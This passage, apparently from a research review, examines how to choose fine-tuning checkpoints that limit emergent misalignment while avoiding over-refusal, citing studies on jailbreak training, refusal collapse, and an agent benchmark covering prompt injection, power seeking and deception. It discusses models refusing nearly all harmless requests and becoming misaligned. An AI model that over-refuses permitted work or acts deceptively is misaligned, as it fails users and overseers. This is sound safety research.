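All these results depend on what counts as safe. Schreiber and Goldstein work backwards from the last checkpoint and accept the first one at which the twins do not differ significantly (p ≥ 0.05). The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the twins were really equal. A high p-value can mean the gap is small, or the measurement is too noisy to reveal a larger one.

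The final DeepSeek-V3.1-Base model with seed 100 had a gap of 1.34 points (p = 0.205), so it counted as unaffected, while the final Qwen3-30B-Base model with seed 200 had a smaller gap of 1.00 points (p < 0.001) and counted as misaligned. The DeepSeek-V3.1-Base gap and its p-value imply a standard error of about 1.06 points, and so a 95% interval from −0.7 to 3.4. That interval includes 3.06, the gap of DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 100, which is one of the clearest cases of misalignment in the study.

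The standard error of 1.06 is also too large for 720 completions per twin. Scores between 0 and 10 have a standard deviation of at most 5, so the standard error should be no more than 0.26. If the test treated each completion separately, at least one twin must have had fewer than about 50 usable scores. A likely reason is that Schreiber and Goldstein excluded samples that contained reasoning about code, which a model fine-tuned on code may produce often. If so, a checkpoint that writes code more often has fewer scores to compare and passes more easily.

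Any reduction in the number of test scores makes the rule more likely to pass a checkpoint it should reject. Suppose the true gap between the twins is 0.5 points and individual scores have a standard deviation of 3. The rule wrongly passes the checkpoint 11% of the time with 720 scores per twin and 87% of the time with 50.

A safer rule puts the burden of proof on the checkpoint. The developer decides in advance on the largest acceptable gap, called the margin, and accepts a checkpoint only if:

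measured gap + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The left side is a 95% upper confidence limit on the true gap. The table compares the two rules on invented results, with a margin of 0.5 and the same standard deviation of 3.

| Scores per twin | Measured gap | p-value | Non-significance rule | Upper limit | Margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.13 | Pass | 1.89 | Fail |
| 720 | 0.10 | 0.53 | Pass | 0.36 | Pass |
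| 3,000 | 0.20 | 0.01 | Fail | 0.33 | Pass |

Under the margin rule, a checkpoint is harder to accept when the test is small, and a very large test no longer causes rejection over a gap too small to matter.

The published gaps and p-values allow a rough check of how much this would change. In 16 of the 23 code runs, the final model showed no significant misalignment. Of those 16, 13 would pass with a margin of 1 point, but only 3 would pass with a margin of 0.5. The other models may be well aligned, but the tests were too small to rule out a gap of half a point.

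A drop of only half a point in the average could mean that 5% of completions fell from 10 to 0. A developer who worries about rare, severe failures should set the margin on the share of very low scores instead of the average.

Searching backwards can pick a misaligned checkpoint, because each one it tests might pass by luck. Suppose the gap is significant at steps 20 and 24, not at 28, and again at 32 and every later check. The rule picks step 28, although the model had probably become misaligned by step 20. Taking the last checkpoint before the first failure would avoid this. It is also the only option for a developer who stops the run at the first failure, because there are no later checkpoints to search.

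Schreiber and Goldstein did not test the chosen checkpoints on a separate set of prompts. The scores they used to select the checkpoints are also the evidence that those checkpoints are safe, so some selection bias is likely. They could have chosen each checkpoint with half of the 240 sentences and tested it on the other half, though both halves would have given noisier results.

### Misalignment that a prompt brings back

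Schreiber and Goldstein examined two early-stopped models more closely by adding system prompts meant to bring out misalignment. A system prompt is an instruction the model receives before the user's message. The table shows the share of completions that scored 3 or lower.

| Model and prompt | Secure twin | Stopped early | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, "evil" prompt | 36% | 45% | 74% |
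| Qwen3-235B, three adversarial prompts | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

For DeepSeek-V3.1, stopping early seems to have prevented most of the additional misalignment. With prompts that mentioned code, the early-stopped model did better than its secure twin, at 36–45% compared with 60–64%. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B was much closer to the fully trained model. Its tendency to misbehave had largely formed by the chosen checkpoint, but ordinary prompts did not bring it out. The paper's discussion describes early-stopped models as comparable to their secure twins when prompts mention code, but this is true only of DeepSeek-V3.1.

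Matching the secure twin is also a weak standard of safety, because a checkpoint can do so and still be much worse than the model was before fine-tuning. Even with no system prompt, 22% of the DeepSeek-V3.1 twin's completions scored 3 or lower. Developers deciding whether to release a model should therefore compare its checkpoints with the original model, which also avoids training a twin.

### Learning more slowly instead

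Early stopping needs intermediate checkpoints, which Schreiber and Goldstein could not get for GPT-4o because OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the final model. They tried training on the data one portion at a time, but small portions had no measurable effect and large ones went past the point where training should have stopped. They lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The gap between the twins shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, a 76.5% reduction, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance.

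Lowering the learning rate may have the same effect as early stopping. In the linear theory, a full run at 3% of the learning rate gets about as far as 3% of a run at the full rate. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that slower training may also lead the model to a narrower solution, in which it learns the task without the wider change. Slower training could then help where early stopping cannot, but they did not test this. Zhang and colleagues found no such solution in their schedule experiments, though they covered only one model and one dataset.

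Schreiber and Goldstein tried only one reduced rate, so the best setting for GPT-4o is unknown. They extrapolated from the open models to estimate that access to checkpoints would remove 95–100% of GPT-4o's misalignment.

### Blocking the harmful change

Developers can also try to hold misalignment back while the model goes on learning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They looked for features that caused misalignment when they pushed them one way in the original model, and reduced it when they pushed them the other way in a misaligned model. They selected 20 and added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

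total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ · penalty

The penalty is zero unless one of the 20 features moves in the harmful direction, past its level in the original model. The strength λ sets how large the penalty is for such a movement.

Without the penalty, a model with 8 billion weights trained for one epoch on incorrect financial advice gave misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated questions. Setting the penalty's strength, λ, to 1,000 reduced this to 21%. Setting it to 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Across six kinds of training data, a strength between these two removed 93% of the misalignment and reduced performance on the narrow task by about 4%. For bad advice, this is a much better result than stopping early, which preserved little of the performance on the task.

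When training continued, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties, and with λ = 3,000 it was back at about 32% after two epochs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced this to the layer where they had applied the penalty. When they replaced that layer's activity with the original model's while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers, the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal was therefore still reaching that layer, apparently through features outside the chosen 20. Misalignment stayed lower when they also blocked newly found features.

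A run with such a penalty still needs a stopping rule, and a good result after one epoch is no evidence about the second. The 20 blocked features are also a poor warning signal, because training has pushed their values toward normal and they can remain near normal while the behaviour gets worse.

### When harmless data weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to fulfil harmful requests, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. This problem differs from emergent misalignment, and a test for one may miss the other. GPT-4o trained on insecure code refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the same model trained on secure code, but its truthfulness score was nearly 20 points lower. Rao and colleagues likewise saw no strong signal on a standard set of harmful requests.

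Refusals can weaken very early in fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier findings that the rate of harmful answers sometimes levels off at a high value after fine-tuning on as few as 100 examples. With batches of eight, one pass over 100 examples takes 13 steps, so a first check at step 25 would come too late. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews explanations that would fit such a quick loss. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or it may depend on a small share of the weights, so a small change could undo it.

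The damage can shrink with further training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets, including school mathematics and science questions. They trained for five epochs and tested the models on 1,840 unsafe prompts after each one. The share of harmful answers generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and only the smallest was less safe on average.

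Accuracy on the new task was usually highest in the last epoch. Stopping after one or two epochs could therefore give a model that was both less safe and less accurate than the final one, the opposite of what happened with insecure code. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovered. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that directs a model towards refusal, and that this explains both why safety was easily lost and why it recovered.

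Recovery also depends on the data. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied datasets that teach a model to answer harmless requests it had tended to refuse. With some of these datasets, harmful answers increased early in training but had largely declined by step 300, while with others much of the increase remained. After such training, the responses of a model with 8 billion weights to one set of harmful requests averaged 2.82 on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary harmless data. An automatic content filter flagged none of the damaging examples, so a developer who relied on filtering the data would get no warning and would have to test the checkpoints.

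### Unsafe or only incoherent?

Some apparent losses of safety are losses of ability. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, some models began to answer every prompt in that form, including the unsafe ones. The automatic judge marked many of these single-character answers as unsafe, although an answer like "B" can't help anyone do harm. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49% for one model and from 7% to 36% for another. A stopping rule based on these rates would react to a change in answer format.

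Incoherence can also hide harm. Rao and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if it is also reasonably coherent, so a model whose answers become incoherent looks better aligned. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers to 200 prompts at one checkpoint, all of them coherent. At a later checkpoint, 80 answers are incoherent and 12 of the other 120 are harmful. If incoherent answers count as harmless, the harmful rate falls from 10% to 6%. If the judge flags half of the incoherent answers as harmful, the rate rises to 26%. Among coherent answers, the rate is 10% at both checkpoints.

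Loss of ability does not explain every case. The model that Wang and colleagues damaged with harmless data refused 3.5% of ordinary requests, up from 3.0%, so its general behaviour had not collapsed. But they did not measure the quality of its answers to those requests.

The choice of safety test adds further uncertainty. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on school mathematics, one became safer than the original on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another. Over five epochs of general instruction training, the smallest model gave fewer harmful answers but also refused less often. Both were possible because some answers complied without being harmful.

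Developers can limit these errors by recording, at every checkpoint, the share of answers that are coherent and the share of those that are harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always using a separate language model to measure the perplexity of the answers to the safety prompts. If a model will only be used to choose between options, they suggest rewriting the unsafe prompts as multiple-choice questions so that the test matches that use.

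## When should safety fine-tuning stop?

Developers often fine-tune a model for safety by training it on examples of refusing harmful requests. The share of held-out harmful requests that the model refuses can keep rising while the model also refuses more harmless ones. A patience rule that tracks only this share lets such training continue, and may return a checkpoint that refuses almost everything. Training on a learned reward has the same problem if the reward is higher for refusals.

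### Four checkpoints and three ways to choose

Suppose a developer saves four checkpoints during safety fine-tuning and tests each one on held-out harmful and harmless requests.

| Checkpoint | Harmful requests that get a harmful answer | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests answered well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 2% | 80% |
| B | 5% | 6% | 79% |
| C | 2% | 13% | 73% |
| D | 1% | 35% | 54% |

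Checkpoint B has the lowest average of the two error rates, at 5.5%. Checkpoint D gives the fewest harmful answers. A developer who accepts at most 3% harmful answers and wants the least over-refusal within that limit would choose C.

Averaging gives a percentage point of harmful answers the same weight as a percentage point of needless refusals, though developers seldom consider them equally bad. It also doesn't account for how rare harmful requests are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Over a million requests, choosing C instead of B prevents 30 harmful answers but causes about 70,000 more needless refusals, or 2,300 for each harmful answer prevented. Choosing D instead of C prevents only ten more harmful answers, with about 22,000 more needless refusals for each. A developer might accept 2,300 needless refusals to prevent one answer that helps someone build a weapon, but not to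 prevent one insult.

A developer who can assign a weight to each kind of error could choose the checkpoint with the lowest weighted total. Otherwise, setting a harm limit in advance is simpler. If no checkpoint meets the limit, the developer has to change the training.

The size of the harmful test set also affects the choice. If C gives six harmful answers to 300 harmful requests, the measured rate is 2%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 3.9%. A cautious developer who applies the 3% limit to the upper bound has to reject C and take D, whose upper bound is 2.6%. With 1,000 requests and the same measured rate, C's upper bound falls to 2.9% and it passes. The 700 extra test prompts would therefore let the developer choose C, with 13% over-refusal, instead of D, with 35%.

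### Refusing anything that looks like an attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request, for example as a role-play, to get past a model's refusals. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) used a model's own failures to choose which jailbreaks to train on. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and had three automatic judges vote on whether each answer was harmful. They kept the prompts that sometimes, but not always, produced harmful answers, and paired each with one of the model's own safe answers.

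They then trained on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half. In two further runs, they alternated the jailbreaks with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers. They tested the trained models on three safety sets and three over-refusal sets. The table shows results on one safety set and two over-refusal sets for a model with 8 billion weights.

| Training data | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
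|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, with harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, with harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone made the model refuse most prompts that looked like an attack. The same amount of training on ordinary harmless prompts raised these refusals by only 8–10 points, so most of the increase came from the jailbreak data. The effect was stronger in a model with 3 billion weights, which refused 90% of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks and 55% of the plain ones after training on the hardest half.

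The best choice among the four trained models depends heavily on the harm limit. If the limit is 8%, a developer can choose the model that refuses 30% of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts. The lowest available refusal rate rises to 49% if the limit is 6%, and to 79% if it is 5%.

A limit on one safety set is also not enough. On the second safety set, the larger model trained on the random half gave harmful answers to 4.4% of prompts, up from 3.2% before training, although Gupta and colleagues write that all three safety scores stayed well below the original model's when harmless prompts were added.

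Gupta and colleagues reported every run at the point where it had used half of the jailbreaks, rather than choosing a checkpoint with a validation set. They chose this cutoff because the easier half rarely produced harmful answers, and they acknowledge that they set it after inspecting how difficult the prompts were. Their settings saved a checkpoint every five steps, which gives more than 20 before the cutoff, but they report test results for only one per run. A shorter run on the hardest prompts might have kept much of the safety gain with less over-refusal.

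### How other studies chose a checkpoint

A common approach is to fix the length of training in advance. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trained its smallest model for three epochs and two larger ones for four. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) also used fixed numbers of epochs to compare several ways of generating refusals of harmful political requests. By the fourth epoch, one of these methods had reduced unsafe answers on broader harmful requests from 26.3% to 0.1%, but over-refusal on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, had risen from 2% to 74%.

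*C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses refusal fine-tuning as a baseline and measures both rates on 500 harmful and 500 harmless held-out prompts. It uses the trained checkpoint as is, and the stated reason is that such fine-tuning has no adjustable strength setting. But the number of training steps is such a setting, and an earlier checkpoint might have been a stronger baseline.

Other studies chose checkpoints by the model's behaviour. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried 108 combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of epochs with 1,200 training examples. It scored every checkpoint on two sets of harmful requests and on XSTest, and looked for a good balance across the three. With so many candidates, the winning scores probably include some selection bias.

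In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models both to refuse unsafe requests and to decline questions they could not answer. They chose among the trained versions based on general ability, wrong answers, refusals of unsafe requests and refusals of safe ones, rather than training loss alone.

One Llama model refused 15% of XSTest's safe prompts when safety training was the second of the two stages, and 75% when it was the first. Both versions refused all of XSTest's unsafe prompts, so the refusal rate on those prompts could not distinguish them. A later stage of fine-tuning can therefore change how often a model refuses safe prompts, just as ordinary fine-tuning can weaken its refusals of unsafe ones. Developers need to measure both rates again after the last stage.

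### Five steps from selective to useless

Experiments with Arabic show how little extra training can ruin a model. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five models and tested them on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts. In one experiment, the training data contained only refusals, in batches of 32. The table gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless prompts refused.

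| Step | ALLaM 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% / 19% | 80% / 10% | 70% / 8% |
| 5 | 92% / 30% | 93% / 27% | 74% / 9% |
| 10 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 92% / 18% |
| 15 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98% / 39% |
| 30 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 85% |

Between steps 5 and 10, the Llama model was trained on only 160 examples and went from refusing about a quarter of harmless prompts to refusing all of them. The first five steps were a warm-up with a lower learning rate, which may be why this increase in refusals came just afterwards. A developer who checked every 25 steps would have found no usable checkpoint for ALLaM or Llama.

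Zbib and colleagues got better results by mixing refusals with helpful answers. For each model, they chose the version with the least over-refusal among those that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts. The chosen versions refused 14–23% of harmless prompts.

For Qwen 7B, stopping early would have worked as well as using mixed data. After ten steps of training on refusals alone, the model refused 92.0% of harmful prompts and 18.4% of harmless ones, compared with 92.4% and 18.6% for the version chosen from the mixed-data runs. The data mattered much more for ALLaM. It refused 92.3% of harmful prompts in both cases, but it refused 30.0% of harmless prompts after five steps of training on refusals alone and 16.5% with the chosen mixture. These comparisons rest on single runs, but they suggest that early stopping can't always make up for one-sided data.

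Training length also had different effects with mixed data. The next table shows checkpoints from runs in which 30% of the examples were refusals, again listing refusals of harmful prompts first.

| Model | Step 50 | Middle checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Choice under the 90% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 98% / 40% | 94% / 25% | 92% / 19% | Last |
| Fanar 9B | 87% / 13% | 92% / 19% | 88% / 13% | Middle |
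| Llama 8B | 97% / 35% | 97% / 42% | 96% / 37% | Step 50 |
| Qwen 3B | 93% / 25% | 96% / 36% | 96% / 36% | Step 50 |
| Qwen 7B | 95% / 26% | 98% / 40% | 97% / 33% | Step 50 |

Longer training halved ALLaM's over-refusal but also made it refuse fewer harmful prompts. For the Llama and Qwen models, the earliest checkpoint was best. A stopping time that worked for one model is therefore a poor guide for another.

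Zbib and colleagues kept their test prompts out of training, but apparently used the same prompts to select the best versions and to report their scores, which leaves some selection bias. When they repeated the selected runs with new random seeds, four models stayed above 90% every time. Fanar did so in two of three runs and averaged 89.95%. A stricter requirement of 95% would have raised over-refusal by about 8 to 23 points for four models, and no tested version of Fanar met that requirement.

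Refusals are only a rough measure of harm. Reviewers read 44 answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt and found 25 of them harmful. The others were partial refusals, confused answers or safe suggestions. A developer who sets a harm limit should therefore count harmful answers directly.

### Robust overfitting in image classifiers

Earlier work on image classifiers showed that training a model to resist attacks can go on too long. In adversarial training, a program alters each training image slightly to make the network misclassify it, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. Robust error is the share of images the network gets wrong under such an attack.

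Rice, Wong and Kolter (*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, 2020) found that robust test error on CIFAR-10 fell to 43.2% shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the training loss kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. On ImageNet, robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5% in one setting.

Part of the progress credited to newer methods came from keeping an early checkpoint. Researchers regarded TRADES as a substantial improvement on ordinary adversarial training, and its reported robust error was 43.4%. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6%. Ordinary adversarial training reached 42.3% at its best checkpoint with the same network design and attack as the original TRADES test.

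Those comparisons used the test set to pick the checkpoint, which favours both methods. In a separate experiment with a smaller network, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose the checkpoint. Its robust test error was 46.9%, close to the run's best of 46.7%. None of the other remedies they tried, including penalties on the weights, did better on its own than early stopping.

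In these experiments, the robustness score itself got worse, so an ordinary stopping rule based on that score could find a good checkpoint. Refusal training needs a second score because the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests may never fall. Developers can't use the image results to decide when to stop training a language model, but the results do show that a fair comparison of safety methods requires giving each one the same chance to stop early.

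### What should the held-out tests contain?

To find out whether refusals carry over to requests unlike the training data, developers need to hold out whole types of prompt:

- **New wordings.** Zbib and colleagues tested their chosen models on Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. The chosen Qwen 7B model had refused 92.4% of harmful prompts in standard Arabic, but it refused only 43.3% in Arabizi. The two sets contained different prompts, and the automatic judge was less accurate on Arabizi. But the original model showed a similar drop, from 88.6% to 30.0%, when the same prompts appeared in both forms.
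- **New kinds of attack.** If training includes role-play jailbreaks, the held-out set should include attacks that work in another way. The harmless set also needs prompts that look like attacks. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, plain harmless prompts showed a refusal rate of 32%, while those that looked like jailbreaks showed 84%.
- **New situations.** A model that refuses a dangerous request in a conversation may still take a harmful action when it works with tools.

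Chen and colleagues built such differences into their August 2026 study of AI agents that invent training methods. For four of the ten alignment failures, the table shows which benchmarks the agents could optimise and which one the researchers withheld.

| Failure | Benchmarks the agents could optimise | Withheld benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Harmful requests with an added string of text, in a role-play or reworded | A different family of jailbreaks |
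| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Three text-based sets | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Text-adventure games and a second benchmark | Other games from the same collection |
| Deception | Three parts of one benchmark | A benchmark with different incentives to deceive |

Some of the withheld benchmarks were more similar to the visible ones than others. Generalising to unseen games from a familiar collection is easier than generalising from text to tool use.

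Chen and colleagues scored each method by calculating how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score it closed on each benchmark, then taking the geometric mean. A method that closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 16% on another scores √(0.64 × 0.16) = 0.32, compared with an ordinary average of 0.40. If a method doesn't improve on one of the benchmarks, its score is zero. A large gain on one benchmark therefore can't hide a failure on another, as it can when choosing by the best average.

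Anthropic, which published the study, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing scores, and the agents' figure includes some selection bias.

The study's check for side effects was weaker. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval lay entirely below the original model's on any of three benchmarks, which covered knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet all ten passed. With these sample sizes, the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Relying on this check has the same flaw as accepting a checkpoint because its misalignment isn't statistically significant. None of the three benchmarks measures over-refusal, though in later experiments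 on larger models the researchers also rejected methods that increased it.

Even a broad set of tests can miss the situation in which a model misbehaves. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests can catch a repeat of the same failure but may miss a new one.

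### Which recommendations have evidence behind them?

| Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|
| Measure over-refusal as well as harmful answers | Strong. Several studies found large increases in over-refusal while safety scores improved |
| Check every few steps at the start | Good for training on refusals alone, where three of five models collapsed within ten steps |
| Choose the stopping time separately for each model | Moderate. The best checkpoint differed across five models, mostly in single runs |
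| Include harmless prompts in the training data | Good. This reduced over-refusal in both models of Gupta and colleagues, at some cost in safety |
| Hold out new wordings, attacks and situations | Good. Results on familiar prompts sometimes failed to carry over |
| Set a harm limit, then minimise over-refusal | Reasonable. The right limit is a value judgement |
| Apply the limit to the upper end of the confidence interval | Reasonable. It follows from sampling theory, but these studies did not test it as a stopping rule |
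| Choose on one set of prompts and report results on another | Well supported in general, because it removes selection bias from the reported score |

The evidence for measuring both rates is much stronger than the evidence for any particular stopping rule. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Zbib and colleagues used one set of prompts to choose a checkpoint and another set to compare it with the final checkpoint. To run this comparison, a developer can save checkpoints every few steps, choose one by applying the harm limit on half of the prompts, and measure both rates for the chosen and final checkpoints on the other half.
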